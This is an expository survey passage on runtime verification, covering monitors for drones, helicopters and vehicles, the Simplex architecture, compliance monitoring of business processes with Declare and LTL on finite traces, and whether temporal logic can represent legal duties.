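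The best-documented test of R2U2 used data from a real fault. During a flight test campaign, NASA had to ground the Swift drone for 48 hours while engineers looked for the cause of a problem that disrupted data transmission. A configuration mismatch had made buffers overflow, which corrupted more and more data packets from the magnetometer, a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field. When researchers later replayed the recorded data to R2U2, it diagnosed the problem in real time.

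The rules for this test required about 64 packets per second and allowed no more than one bad packet every 30 seconds. Another rule compared sensors. The magnetometer should register movement when the drone turns, and the rule forbade three failures to do so that followed each other within 100 seconds. Different faults can break the same rules, so the Bayesian network combined the results of six observers to choose among five possible faults. It could distinguish most of them. In one case the observers' results fitted both a broken sensor and an error in the receiving computer, and the network rated a broken sensor more likely only because sensors break more often.

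Rozier and Schumann conclude that R2U2 could have avoided the delay. The replay supports this only in part, because it took place after the fault was known, and engineers would have had to put the same rules on board before the flight.

### RTLola

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Saarland University used RTLola, another stream language, to monitor DLR's unmanned helicopter superARTIS. Every Copilot stream has one value per tick, whereas RTLola accepts sensor readings whenever they arrive and can combine them over a period of real time.

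*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) introduces RTLola with a rule for an altimeter. An input stream contains the measured heights, and an output stream gives their average over the last two minutes, which the monitor computes once per second. The monitor warns if the current height differs from that average by more than 50. A warning can mean that the sensor is faulty or that the height has changed unexpectedly. If the heights are in metres, a steady climb of one metre per second would also trigger a warning, because the average would eventually lag 60 metres behind.

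For this rule, the monitor only has to store a sum and a count of the readings for each of the last 120 seconds, however many readings the altimeter sends. RTLola's compiler can therefore calculate before the flight how much memory a specification needs.

The compiler turns the specification into a circuit on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure. The monitor can't slow down the flight software because the chip shares no processor time or memory with it. Baumeister and colleagues compiled three specifications for a reconnaissance mission, and each needed at most 600 bytes of memory and about 2.1 watts at peak load. The chip received its data from the helicopter's logger, which had spare capacity.

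One of the three specifications covered a geofence, the boundary of the area where the helicopter may fly. At every position update, the monitor draws a line from the previous position to the new one and checks whether it crosses any of the fence's twelve sides. When the team replayed the log of a past mission, the monitor detected all twelve crossings. It had to rely on the helicopter's own position estimate, and Baumeister and colleagues suggest that errors in this estimate may explain why the helicopter crossed the fence.

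The other specifications therefore checked the sensors. People had pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed backyard, where reflected satellite signals produced errors of up to 1.5 metres per second in its GPS speed. On the data from this experiment, the monitor reported 113 violations by the GPS receiver alone and another 36 disagreements between the receiver and the motion sensors. Many of the 113 had the same cause, so there were fewer separate problems than alarms. These results come from replayed logs, so the monitor had no influence on the helicopter. A flight test was scheduled when the paper appeared.

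Engineers later put RTLola monitors into Volocopter's electric aircraft. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) reports that the specification stayed stable while the aircraft's hardware and software changed often, and that each stage of development needed a new connection between the monitor and its data. It recommends keeping the specification separate from that connection, much as MaC did with its two scripts.

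### A road vehicle with closed components

Carmakers buy many components from suppliers and can't insert probes into them. *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, a 2015 doctoral thesis, describes a monitor for systems with such black-box components. A case study used one such monitor, EgMon, on an autonomous research vehicle. EgMon passively read messages on the vehicle's internal network and derived its atomic propositions from them. For example, a speed message could determine whether "the vehicle is moving" is true. EgMon could not check any rule that depended on a value the components did not send over the network.

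The researchers wrote the vehicle's safety requirements in metric temporal logic, with an upper time limit on every future operator. EgMon reported a violation as soon as the messages showed it, instead of waiting for the time limit. It found violations of several safety requirements in logs from the vehicle's tests. The thesis also reports that the embedded monitor could keep up with the traffic when logs from a network bus were replayed in real time. It includes a template for arguing that engineers can attach such a monitor to a vehicle without making the vehicle less safe.

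### Simplex

None of these tests settled what should happen after an alarm. Pike and colleagues list this "steering problem" among the questions they had not addressed. Goodloe and colleagues count the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, an older answer to the problem, among the roots of runtime verification.

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex, which uses two controllers for the same machine. A complex controller with good performance normally operates the machine. A simple one performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. At every control cycle, a monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if the complex one ran for one more cycle. If not, the simple controller takes over.

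Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a = 20²/10 = 40 metres to stop. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the complex controller could at worst accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared. The car would then have travelled another 2.0 metres, be moving at 20.3 metres per second and need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller once the gap is below about 43.2 metres, whereas a monitor for the rule "the car never hits anything" would report a violation only at the collision.

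The safety argument works by induction. At the start, the simple controller can stop the car in time. In every later cycle, either this remains true or the monitor has already switched to the simple controller. The argument assumes nothing about the complex controller except the limit on its acceleration. An unverified component can therefore fly an aircraft under Simplex, provided it can't interfere with the monitor, the switch or the simple controller.

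The proof applies only when its physical assumptions hold. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 67 metres to stop, so a switch at 43 metres comes too late. The gap also has to be measured correctly. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) applies a related method to adaptive cruise control, with a main controller that is assumed to be faulty. Because the car ahead is moving, the monitor uses a curve that relates speed to distance.

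### Certifying partly at run time

Aviation authorities traditionally certify software before it flies. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, argued that monitors could do part of this work during operation. He wrote the case for a system's safety as

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

which means that the design S satisfies the requirement R as long as the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Engineers can establish this implication in advance. Whether the assumptions hold on a particular flight is a separate matter, and a monitor can sometimes check them as the flight goes on. It can also check R directly.

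Rushby saw little use in monitoring the detailed requirements of each piece of software, because certified software nearly always meets them. He expected most failures to come from false assumptions. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system rated healthier couldn't send its commands to the data bus. Its commands were correct, so a monitor of its detailed requirements would have detected no violation. Rushby proposed monitoring a rule for the whole system instead, such as that the pumps must run at least once an hour, which is a safety property because it has a time limit.

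The argument requires that someone write down the assumptions and that the monitor be able to observe whether they hold. Rushby wants to take the assumptions from an assurance case, a document that sets out the claims about a system's safety with the supporting evidence and reasoning. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth made wild movements after a unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure allowed for only one. Rushby concedes that no monitor could have checked this assumption directly, since it is often impossible to tell which component is faulty. For such cases he suggests recording how the software behaves during tests and looking for departures from that behavior. A departure may mean only that the tests missed a harmless situation, so he would often just log it.

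The response to an alarm can also be worse than the fault. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a major upset when their displays went blank. The display system had measured a real roll of more than 40 degrees per second, treated it as implausible and reset itself. Rushby concludes that engineers should plan responses for the aircraft as a whole, because a reset that makes sense for one unit may endanger the flight. He also wants monitoring to supplement pre-deployment certification, not replace it.

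Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, take up a similar idea at NASA, connecting the assurance case to the ground control system so that operators can re-evaluate the case's justifications during a mission. However, Kempa (2019), in *Embedding runtime verification post-deployment for real-time health management of safety-critical systems*, notes that monitors were still rare in practice despite repeated calls from industry and universities to use them.

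### Aviation standards and machine learning

Standards bodies have since given monitors a formal role. ASTM F3269, a standard practice published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes an arrangement much like Simplex, in which a monitor and a recovery function keep a complex function within safe bounds. This arrangement doesn't depend on how the complex function works, so it can apply to a learned component. ARP6983, which the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting in 2025, instead covers how developers build and certify machine-learning components. In guidance published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked developers to monitor whether the inputs to such a component stay within the conditions it was designed for. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI.

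This scheme is harder to apply to a component that interprets camera images. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues expect future aircraft to use neural networks to perceive their surroundings, and treat these networks as black boxes. A monitor can compare a network's output with readings from other sensors, but it cannot use a simple threshold to decide whether an image shows a runway.

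The monitors in this section used quantities such as height, pressure and packet rate, which instruments measure in known units and engineers can check against each other. Their rules came from written sources, including flight limits, a sensor's manual and the coordinates of a fence. Simplex and the ASTM practice also need a safe fallback, such as braking or landing, that is still possible when the alarm comes. That last condition has the least evidence, because in the tests of Copilot, R2U2, RTLola and EgMon, the monitors detected faults but did not take control of a vehicle.

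## Checking a running business process against its rules

Business processes also produce traces, but their events are steps of office work, and every trace is supposed to end. A business process is a set of activities that an organisation carries out to reach an outcome, such as settling a loan application. Each application is a case. The bank's software records every step as an event with a case number, an activity, a time and often the employee's name. Together, these events form an event log.

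| Case | Activity | Employee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | receive | Weber | Mon 09:00 |
| 18 | receive | Weber | Mon 09:20 |
| 17 | check credit | Okafor | Mon 10:05 |
| 18 | check income | Okafor | Mon 10:30 |
| 17 | check income | Okafor | Mon 11:10 |
| 18 | check credit | Okafor | Mon 11:45 |
| 17 | decide | Lindt | Tue 09:15 |
| 18 | pay out | Weber | Tue 09:40 |
| 17 | pay out | Weber | Tue 10:00 |

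Sorting the log by case number gives one trace per application. The trace of case 18 is *receive*, *check income*, *check credit*, *pay out*, so the bank paid without a recorded decision. Real logs are much larger. *Compliance monitoring in business processes* (Ly, Maggi and colleagues, 2015) uses a log from a Dutch financial institution with 262,200 events in 13,087 loan cases, or about 20 per application.

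### Comparing a trace with a process model

A process model, which prescribes the steps, is one way to state what should happen. Suppose the bank's model starts with *receive*, continues with the two checks in either order, then requires *decide*, and ends with either *pay out* or *reject*. Conformance checking compares recorded traces with such a model. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main groups of techniques, using a model of the same shape with letters for activities. The simplest derives rules from the model, such as "*decide* must follow *receive*", and counts how many a trace breaks.

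Token replay runs the trace through the model. Tokens mark how far the case has got, and each activity consumes the tokens in front of it and produces new ones behind it. *Receive* consumes the starting token and produces two, one for each check. *Decide* needs a token from both checks. In case 18 the first three activities run normally, but *pay out* needs a token that only *decide* could have produced. The replay adds the missing token and carries on. At the end, the two tokens from the checks are left over. Counting the tokens at the start and the end, the replay has produced six tokens and consumed five. The usual formula for fitness, the degree to which a trace conforms, gives

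½(1 − missing/consumed) + ½(1 − remaining/produced) = ½(1 − 1/5) + ½(1 − 2/6) ≈ 0.73.

Alignments, which Rehse and colleagues call the state of the art, instead look for the execution of the model that is closest to the trace. An activity that appears in both costs nothing. An activity that appears only in the log or only in the model costs 1, unless the analyst sets another price. The cheapest alignment for case 18 is:

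| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | receive | check income | check credit | – | pay out |
| Model | receive | check income | check credit | decide | pay out |

Its cost is 1, for the missing decision. Aligning the trace with a rejected application would cost 3, because the log lacks *decide* and *reject* and has an extra *pay out*. To get the fitness, the analyst divides the lowest cost by the worst-case cost and subtracts the result from 1. In the worst case nothing matches, so the four logged events and the model's five steps all count as deviations, and the fitness is 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89.

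That score is high for a case in which the bank paid out money without deciding to. If the analyst raises the penalty for a skipped decision to 5, the fitness drops to 1 − 5/13 ≈ 0.62, so the score depends on the analyst's judgement about which steps matter. Averaging over many cases hides the problem further. Under the original penalty, a log with 99 perfect cases and this one has a fitness of 0.999. The alignment is more useful than the score because it identifies the missing step.

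Rehse and colleagues report that organisations still make little use of conformance checking. They attribute this partly to the computation it requires, its dependence on process models that may not exist, and its focus on the order of activities.

It also works best on finished cases. At noon on Monday, case 17 has no decision either, but nobody has broken a rule yet. Ly and colleagues therefore distinguish conformance checking, which usually compares completed cases with a full model, from compliance monitoring, which checks running cases against rules. For business processes too, *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024) names state explosion as the drawback of verifying the design in advance.

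### Declare and traces that end

*Declarative Process Specifications* (2022) calls a process model "closed" because the model allows only the executions it describes. Under the loan model, a second credit check would be a deviation, even if an employee had good reason for it. A declarative specification is "open" because it lists constraints and allows any execution that doesn't break one.

Declare is a language for such specifications. Each constraint has a formula in LTL and a graphical symbol, so that people in the business can read it. The table shows five of Declare's patterns with rules for the bank, where *approve* means a decision in the applicant's favour.

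| Pattern | Rule for the bank | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| absence 2 | the bank pays out at most once | ¬F(pay ∧ X F pay) |
| precedence | no payout comes before an approval | (¬pay) W approve |
| response | a payout follows every approval | G(approve → F pay) |
| responded existence | a payout requires a signature, before or after it | F pay → F sign |
| not coexistence | no case contains both a payout and a cancellation | ¬(F pay ∧ F cancel) |

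The precedence rule has the same form as the file server's deletion rule, with different names. The operators have different meanings, though, because Declare uses LTL on finite traces (LTLf). "Always" means up to the last event, and "eventually" means no later than the last event. "Next" has two versions because no event follows the last one. At the last event, the strong version of "next p" is false and the weak version is true.

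Evaluating rules over finite traces removes the difficulty with rules such as G(request → F answer), for which a monitor can never reach a verdict on a server that runs forever. The bank's rule that every approval must lead to a payout has the same form, but the monitor can decide whether it was met when the bank closes the case. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) note in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* that every LTLf formula is monitorable. The end of a loan case is meaningful, unlike the point at which someone stops a test run, but somebody has to record it. If an application is forgotten, its case stays open and the monitor keeps waiting.

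While a case is still running, the monitor checks both whether the trace would satisfy the rule if the case ended now and whether later events could change that. Together, these checks give four possible verdicts, adapted from a semantics that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart developed for programs that run endlessly.

| Verdict | If the case ended now | Possible continuations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
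| permanently satisfied | satisfied | all satisfy the rule | precedence, after an approval |
| temporarily satisfied | satisfied | at least one violates it | response, before any approval |
| temporarily violated | violated | at least one satisfies it | response, after an approval with no payout yet |
| permanently violated | violated | none satisfies it | precedence, after a payout without an approval |

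A temporary violation is normal in a running case. Staff can see from it that something still has to be done, which they could not see from the single verdict "undecided" in the three-valued semantics. A safety property is never temporarily violated, because no later event can undo a violation of it.

The monitor is also easier to build than the one for infinite traces, because an ordinary finite automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy an LTLf rule. An algorithm then gives each state one of four colours. An accepting state is permanently satisfied if all states reachable from it are accepting, and temporarily satisfied otherwise. A non-accepting state is permanently violated if no accepting state is reachable from it, and temporarily violated otherwise. *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic*, by Maggi, Montali and colleagues, introduced coloured automata for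 monitoring business rules. Their monitor could also keep giving useful diagnostics after a violation, which matters because work on a case rarely stops when someone breaks a rule.

### Two rules that can no longer both hold

If the bank approves a loan and the customer then cancels, the response rule requires a payout but the not-coexistence rule forbids one. The bank can still satisfy either rule, but not both, as with the clean-up approval and the audit freeze on the file server.

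| Latest event | Response: approve → later pay | Not coexistence: pay, cancel | Both rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| approve | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated |
| cancel | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated |
| pay out | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated | permanently violated |

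Separate monitors for the two rules would miss the problem at *cancel* because neither verdict changes there, but an automaton for the combined rules detects it. The response rule needs two states, "settled" and "payout due". The not-coexistence rule needs four: "neither", "paid", "cancelled" and "both". Running them in parallel gives eight combined states. The three accepting states pair "settled" with any state except "both".

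After *approve* and *cancel*, the combined automaton is in the state "payout due, cancelled". Another approval or cancellation leaves it there. A payout takes it to "settled, both", and from then on it can only alternate between that state and "payout due, both". None of these states is accepting, so the colouring marks all three as permanently violated. The monitor can therefore report the violation at the cancellation, before anyone has to decide whether to pay. Even before that, in the state after *approve*, it can list *cancel* as an event that would make the rules impossible to satisfy.

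Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models*, added a fifth verdict, "conflict", for rules that have not been violated individually but can no longer all be satisfied. In their example, harbour policy requires a ship that moors to use its engine at some point, and another rule forbids a ship to use both engine and sails. If a ship moors and then sets sail, the two rules are in conflict.

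When a process has dozens of rules, users also need to know which ones conflict. Maggi and colleagues compute conflicting sets, the smallest groups of rules that can no longer all be satisfied together, though each rule still could be on its own. They also compute recovery sets, the smallest groups of rules whose removal would resolve every conflict. In the worst case, the number of conflicting sets grows exponentially with the number of rules, but in their initial experiments only a few rules were still open at a time.

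They tried the method on data from Thales, an electronics company, in which each event was a change in a vessel's navigational status, such as "moored" or "at anchor". An algorithm extracted Declare rules for each type of vessel from one-week excerpts of the logs. The rules for dredgers conflicted as soon as a dredger dropped anchor. The algorithm had checked each rule separately and accepted rules that were still temporarily violated when the excerpt ended. The conflict therefore came from a flaw in the extracted rules and was not evidence of a problem with the dredgers.

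Conflicts can also arise between rules and process models. *Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management* (Alman, Maggi and colleagues, 2021) covers processes that must follow several specifications at once, some of them models and others constraints.

### Constraints about other constraints

The bank's rules conflict because they don't provide for a cancellation after approval. The bank could rewrite both rules to cover the exception. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) offer another solution, the metaconstraint, which is a constraint that can refer to the verdict on another constraint.

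They use the logic LDLf, which adds regular expressions to LTLf without increasing its computational complexity. For each rule and each of the four verdicts, they construct a formula that is true exactly when the rule has that verdict on the trace so far. For example, "temporarily violated" becomes "the trace violates the rule, and some continuation satisfies it". These are ordinary LDLf formulas, so the usual construction turns a metaconstraint into an automaton without a special algorithm.

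One use is to set priorities. The bank can specify that if the response rule and the not-coexistence rule can no longer both hold, the not-coexistence rule takes priority. After an approval and a cancellation, the monitor then checks only that the bank doesn't pay.

Another metaconstraint is compensation. For example, if the bank has paid out and the customer has cancelled, the customer must repay the money. The simpler version counts a repayment even if it happened before the violation, so De Giacomo and colleagues add a reactive version that counts only repayments made afterwards. Researchers who study norms call duties like this, which apply only once someone has broken another duty, contrary-to-duty obligations.

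A metaconstraint can also limit a rule to certain situations. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a customer who has paid for a ticket and may not collect it until they have accepted the company's terms. If the customer accepted the terms before paying, there should be no restriction. The general definition expresses this correctly, but the formula that they print for the example does not:

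[(¬pay)\*; pay; (¬accept)\*] (¬collect ∨ end).

The part in square brackets describes a stretch of the trace, and the star means "any number of times". The formula forbids *collect* immediately after a stretch made up of any number of steps other than *pay*, then *pay* itself, then any number of steps other than *accept*. But the trace *accept*, *pay* also has this form, so a customer who accepted the terms before paying would have to accept them again to get the ticket. Replacing (¬pay)\* with (¬pay ∧ ¬accept)\* corrects the mistake. Anyone who writes such formulas by hand could easily make this mistake, but software that expands the definition automatically would not.

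### What compliance monitoring tools lacked

By the mid-2010s there were many proposals for compliance monitoring but no common way to compare them. Ly and colleagues searched the literature, narrowed 1,605 hits to 60 papers, and added five case studies from fields such as health care and shipping. From these they derived ten functions a monitoring tool may need. They then rated 14 approaches, including three of their own. The last column of the table below counts the approaches they rated as fully supporting each function.

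| Function | Example | Full support (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| time | a skin cancer patient gets an ultrasound appointment within 12 months | 8 |
| data | someone signs the list for payments above €10,000 | 7 |
| resources | the person who validates a project did not take part in it | 7 |
| activities with a duration | two examinations do not overlap | 9 |
| activity life cycle | every start has exactly one completion or cancellation | 3 |
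| several instances of a rule | each order that a client closes has its own delivery | 7 |
| reacting to violations | monitoring continues after a violation | 13 |
| acting before violations | the tool reports a conflict between rules | 4 |
| finding the cause | a patient had both of two alternative operations, or neither | 2 |
| degree of compliance | a ship that is ten minutes late counts as less serious than one two hours late | 2 |

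No approach fully supported more than seven functions. Functions that help the user deal with a violation had the weakest support. Ly and colleagues called for more research on them, giving the example of medical staff who have to react under stress. The counts are a lower bound because the publications on several approaches did not give enough detail for a rating.

There is a trade-off between checking rules about data and acting before a violation, and none of the 14 approaches rated fully supported both. To warn of a conflict, a monitor has to determine whether the process can still continue in a way that satisfies all the rules, and for expressive logics with data no algorithm can do this in every case. MonPoly can therefore report violations of very detailed rules, such as those about files and approval times, but not predict them. Coloured automata can detect conflicts in advance, but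 the tool that Ly and colleagues tested could not express a deadline or compare the employees who carried out two steps.

Ly and colleagues tested their three tools on the Dutch loan log and on a hospital log with 150,291 events. They split each log in two, used an algorithm to extract rules from one half, and replayed the other half as if its events were arriving in real time. On the hospital log, the tool based on coloured automata found conflicts between rules that one of the other tools could not detect.

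The extracted rules describe what usually happened in the process, which is not necessarily what was required. One rule requires a step in the loan process to take between 22 seconds and 2 days, 18 hours, 29 minutes and 28 seconds, a limit that surely comes from the data and not from a regulation. As printed, the list also contains two rules that conflict. One puts *partly submitted* directly before *submitted*, and the other puts *partly submitted* up to 22 seconds after *submitted*, although each happens exactly once per case. The experiment shows what the tools can process, but not whether they would help a bank follow the law, and Ly and colleagues acknowledge that a real-life study with live monitoring was still missing.

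Ten years later, the same five researchers disagreed about how much practice had advanced. In *Reflection on compliance monitoring in business processes* (Ly, Maggi and colleagues, 2026), Fabrizio Maggi writes that compliance monitoring has become a central reason companies adopt declarative rules. Wil van der Aalst finds that most organisations still struggle with it and that commercial products often offer little more than simple queries. He suspects that regulators apply too little pressure. Both may be right, since a product can include declarative rules and still lack explanations and early warnings.

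Van der Aalst also criticises the assumption that every event belongs to one case. An order may contain several items that travel in different shipments, and checking whether the order arrived complete and on time requires following every shipment. The same problem arises when two bank loan applications share a guarantor.

*Predictive Compliance Monitoring in Process-Aware Information Systems* (2022) extends the framework to cover the prediction of violations and adds requirements on the data, including its quality and the ability to combine several sources. Ly and colleagues also see a new reason for monitoring, because business processes now include machine-learned components. Nobody can foresee everything these components will do, so deviations must be detected immediately.

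### Automata or progression

The combined automaton that detects conflicts has the same doubly exponential worst case as the monitors for infinite traces. In business processes it can become too large to build, because the formula is usually a long conjunction of constraints. Winkler and colleagues compared automata with progression, a method that builds no automaton and instead rewrites the formula after every event to what remains to be fulfilled.

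For the bank's two rules, the formula at the start is

G(approve → F pay) ∧ (G ¬pay ∨ G ¬cancel),

where the second part is another way of writing that a payout and a cancellation can't both occur. After *approve*, progression adds the obligation F pay. After *cancel*, the option G ¬cancel has failed and only G ¬pay is left. The remaining formula is

F pay ∧ G ¬pay ∧ G(approve → F pay).

The formula requires a payout and forbids all payouts. A satisfiability checker, a program that determines whether any trace can make a formula true, finds that none can, so the verdict is "permanently violated". Progression finds the conflict at the same event as the automaton, but it considers only the trace that occurs. Its disadvantages are that each new event may require another satisfiability check and that the formula can grow.

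To test the methods on business rules, Winkler and colleagues took public event logs, extracted Declare constraints from each, and monitored the conjunction of the constraints on random traces from the same log. This gave 3,637 formula-trace pairs, each with a time limit of 180 seconds. They also tested a combined method that starts with progression while building the automaton in parallel, then switches to the automaton once it is ready.

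| Method | Pairs finished in time | Share | Median time when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| automaton (built with the Spot library) | 2,621 | 72% | 0.01 s |
| progression | 3,535 | 97% | 0.19 s |
| combined | 3,577 | 98% | 0.11 s |

The automaton method nearly always ran out of time during construction. Winkler and colleagues also used a second set of 4,471 pairs, with formulas from a software synthesis competition. Over both sets, progression handled 18% more pairs than automata, and the combined method about 30% more. On the pairs that automata and progression both finished, automata were about twice as fast.

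Progression had a larger advantage for rules with arithmetic, such as a limit on how much a value may rise from one event to the next. No algorithm can monitor all such rules with full foresight. Of 36 examples from the literature, progression finished 32 and the automaton method finished 19. Progression was faster on every example both methods finished. The sample is small, and Winkler and colleagues know of no comprehensive collection of examples.

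The 180-second time limit applied to each pair separately, so the automaton method had to build its automaton within the time allowed for a single trace. A bank would build the automaton once and use it for thousands of applications. Winkler and colleagues accept that a longer build may be worthwhile then, so the automaton may still be the better choice for a bank with stable rules, if a computer can build it at all.

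## Whether temporal logic can express legal duties

Temporal logic describes what happens in a trace, whereas a law describes what people must do, what they may do, and often what they must do after they have broken it. The computer scientist Guido Governatori argues that temporal logic may be unable to represent these differences. If he is right, many of the compliance monitors in the previous section use a logic unsuited to the laws they check.

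Logics of duty are called deontic logics. Governatori defines their main concepts in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014):

- An obligation legally binds someone to an act or a situation, and failing to bring it about is a violation.
- A prohibition requires someone to avoid an act or a situation, so it is an obligation to do the opposite.
- A permission exists where no obligation or prohibition requires the opposite. Nobody can violate a permission.

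Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only once someone has broken another duty, have long been a problem in deontic logic. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives a version of a well-known puzzle. A manager ought to review the budget, and if she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval. If she doesn't review it, she ought not to submit it. The last rule applies only if she has failed in her first duty, so a logic for norms has to yield sensible conclusions about situations that the norms forbid.

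### A privacy act in LTL

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, tests LTL on a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law. The act has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Anyone who collects personal information illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

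Under the act, medical information doesn't count as personal information. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so section 3 prohibited it from collecting medical information. Governatori put this case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

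To write the act in LTL, Governatori needs a translation for each deontic concept. A prohibition of p applies at every moment, so he writes it as G ¬p. A permission is the absence of a prohibition, or ¬G ¬p. This is equivalent to F p, so he writes "p is permitted" as "p eventually happens". For the defence in section 2, he adds an operator, ⊗, where p ⊗ q is true if p always holds, or if p fails at some point and q holds then or later.

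| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| without an order, no collection of personal information, but destroying it compensates | ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy) |
| with an order, permission to collect personal information | order → F personal |
| if personal information is off limits, so is medical information | G ¬personal → G ¬medical |
| permission for personal information extends to medical information | F personal → F medical |

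In the company's trace, *personal* and *medical* are true at the first point, *destroy* is true at the second, and *order* is never true. The ⊗ formula holds because the destruction follows the illegal collection. The rule about court orders holds because there is no order. G ¬personal → G ¬medical holds because the company collected personal information, which makes the condition false. The last formula holds because the company collected both kinds. A monitor for these formulas would therefore report no violation.

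The encoding is also wrong in the other direction. A company that gets a court order and then decides not to collect anything violates order → F personal, because the formula changes "may collect" to "will collect".

### Which premise fails

The argument against LTL has four premises:

1. A logic for law must represent permissions, because they determine which prohibitions apply.
2. In LTL, a standing prohibition of p is G ¬p.
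3. A permission is the absence of a prohibition, so in LTL it is F p.
4. With these translations, LTL accepts a trace that lawyers consider illegal.

The company's trace confirms the fourth premise. The first premise is a reasonable requirement for a language for writing laws, since section 3 refers to a permission. It is less clear that a monitor needs to represent permissions, because in this act they depend only on whether there is a court order.

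The main mistake is in the second premise. The prohibition applies whatever the company does, but G ¬personal becomes false when the company breaks the prohibition. In the formula for medical information, this has the same effect as lifting the prohibition. The third premise is standard in deontic logic, but it leads to F p only because of the translation in the second premise.

Governatori concedes much of this. He writes that he has shown the failure of one formalisation, not of LTL itself, and he agrees that F is a strange way to express permission. He defends it by arguing that F follows naturally if a permission is the lack of a prohibition, and that LTL has no permissions without it. He also points out that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission, so time is not the only source of the problem. In that logic, an act is permitted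 if it occurs in at least one legally acceptable state, and a state with a compensated violation still counts as acceptable.

### Replies to the objection

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the paradox comes from the translation. They don't translate "permitted" at all. Instead, they write one formula for each legal outcome:

| Outcome | Formula |
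|---|---|
| fully compliant | G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| weakly compliant (every violation compensated) | F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical) |
| violating | F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy))) |

Every trace satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The company's trace is violating, because at its first point the company collects medical information without an order.

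This shows that LTL can separate legal traces from illegal ones in Governatori's own example. But the formulas no longer contain the rule in section 3. Somebody worked out that permission to collect personal information depends only on a court order, and wrote *order* in its place. Governatori had anticipated such encodings and called them useless, because people must do the legal reasoning first and because a specification derived from the traces will always fit those traces. Alechina and colleagues avoid the second problem, since they derived their formulas from the act and can check new traces against them, but their approach still requires people to do the legal reasoning first. If parliament amended section 1 so that consent also permitted collection, the meaning of section 3 would change automatically, but an engineer would have to change all three formulas.

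A monitor would need a deadline for the destruction, as it would for the file server's rule about answering requests. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set one. They also suggest replacing *destroy* with ¬read U destroyed, which requires that nobody access the data before it is destroyed.

Other researchers represent duties and violations explicitly. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes a logic in which a special proposition marks a violation if a deadline arrives before the required action. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) connects norms with violations, deadlines, repairs and punishments, and suggests labelling each violation with its time, so that repeated violations of one norm by the same agent remain distinct. For the privacy act, one could introduce the propositions *mayPersonal* and *mayMedical* and define them by

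G(mayPersonal ↔ order) ∧ G(mayMedical ↔ mayPersonal).

A trace then violates section 3 at any point where medical ∧ ¬mayMedical is true, such as the first point of the company's trace. This version preserves the structure of the act, so the amendment about consent would change only the definition of *mayPersonal*. It answers the objection for monitoring. However, a permission in LTL is now one more fact about the trace, and someone still has to define it by listing every condition and exception.

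### Defeasible rules and Regorous

Defeasible logic handles exceptions differently. Its rules hold "typically", and a rule can override another that reaches the opposite conclusion. Governatori's compliance checker, Regorous, combines defeasible logic with a deontic logic of violations. In simplified notation, the privacy act becomes

- r₁: ⇒ forbidden(personal), compensated by obligatory(destroy)
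- r₂: order ⇒ permitted(personal), which overrides r₁
- r₃: ⇒ forbidden(medical)
- r₄: permitted(personal) ⇒ permitted(medical), which overrides r₃

The company has no order, so r₂ doesn't apply. Without a permission for personal information, r₄ doesn't apply either, and both prohibitions stay in force. Destroying the personal information compensates for collecting it, but nothing compensates for collecting the medical information. To add consent as an exception, a lawyer would write one new rule that overrides r₁ and leave the others unchanged.

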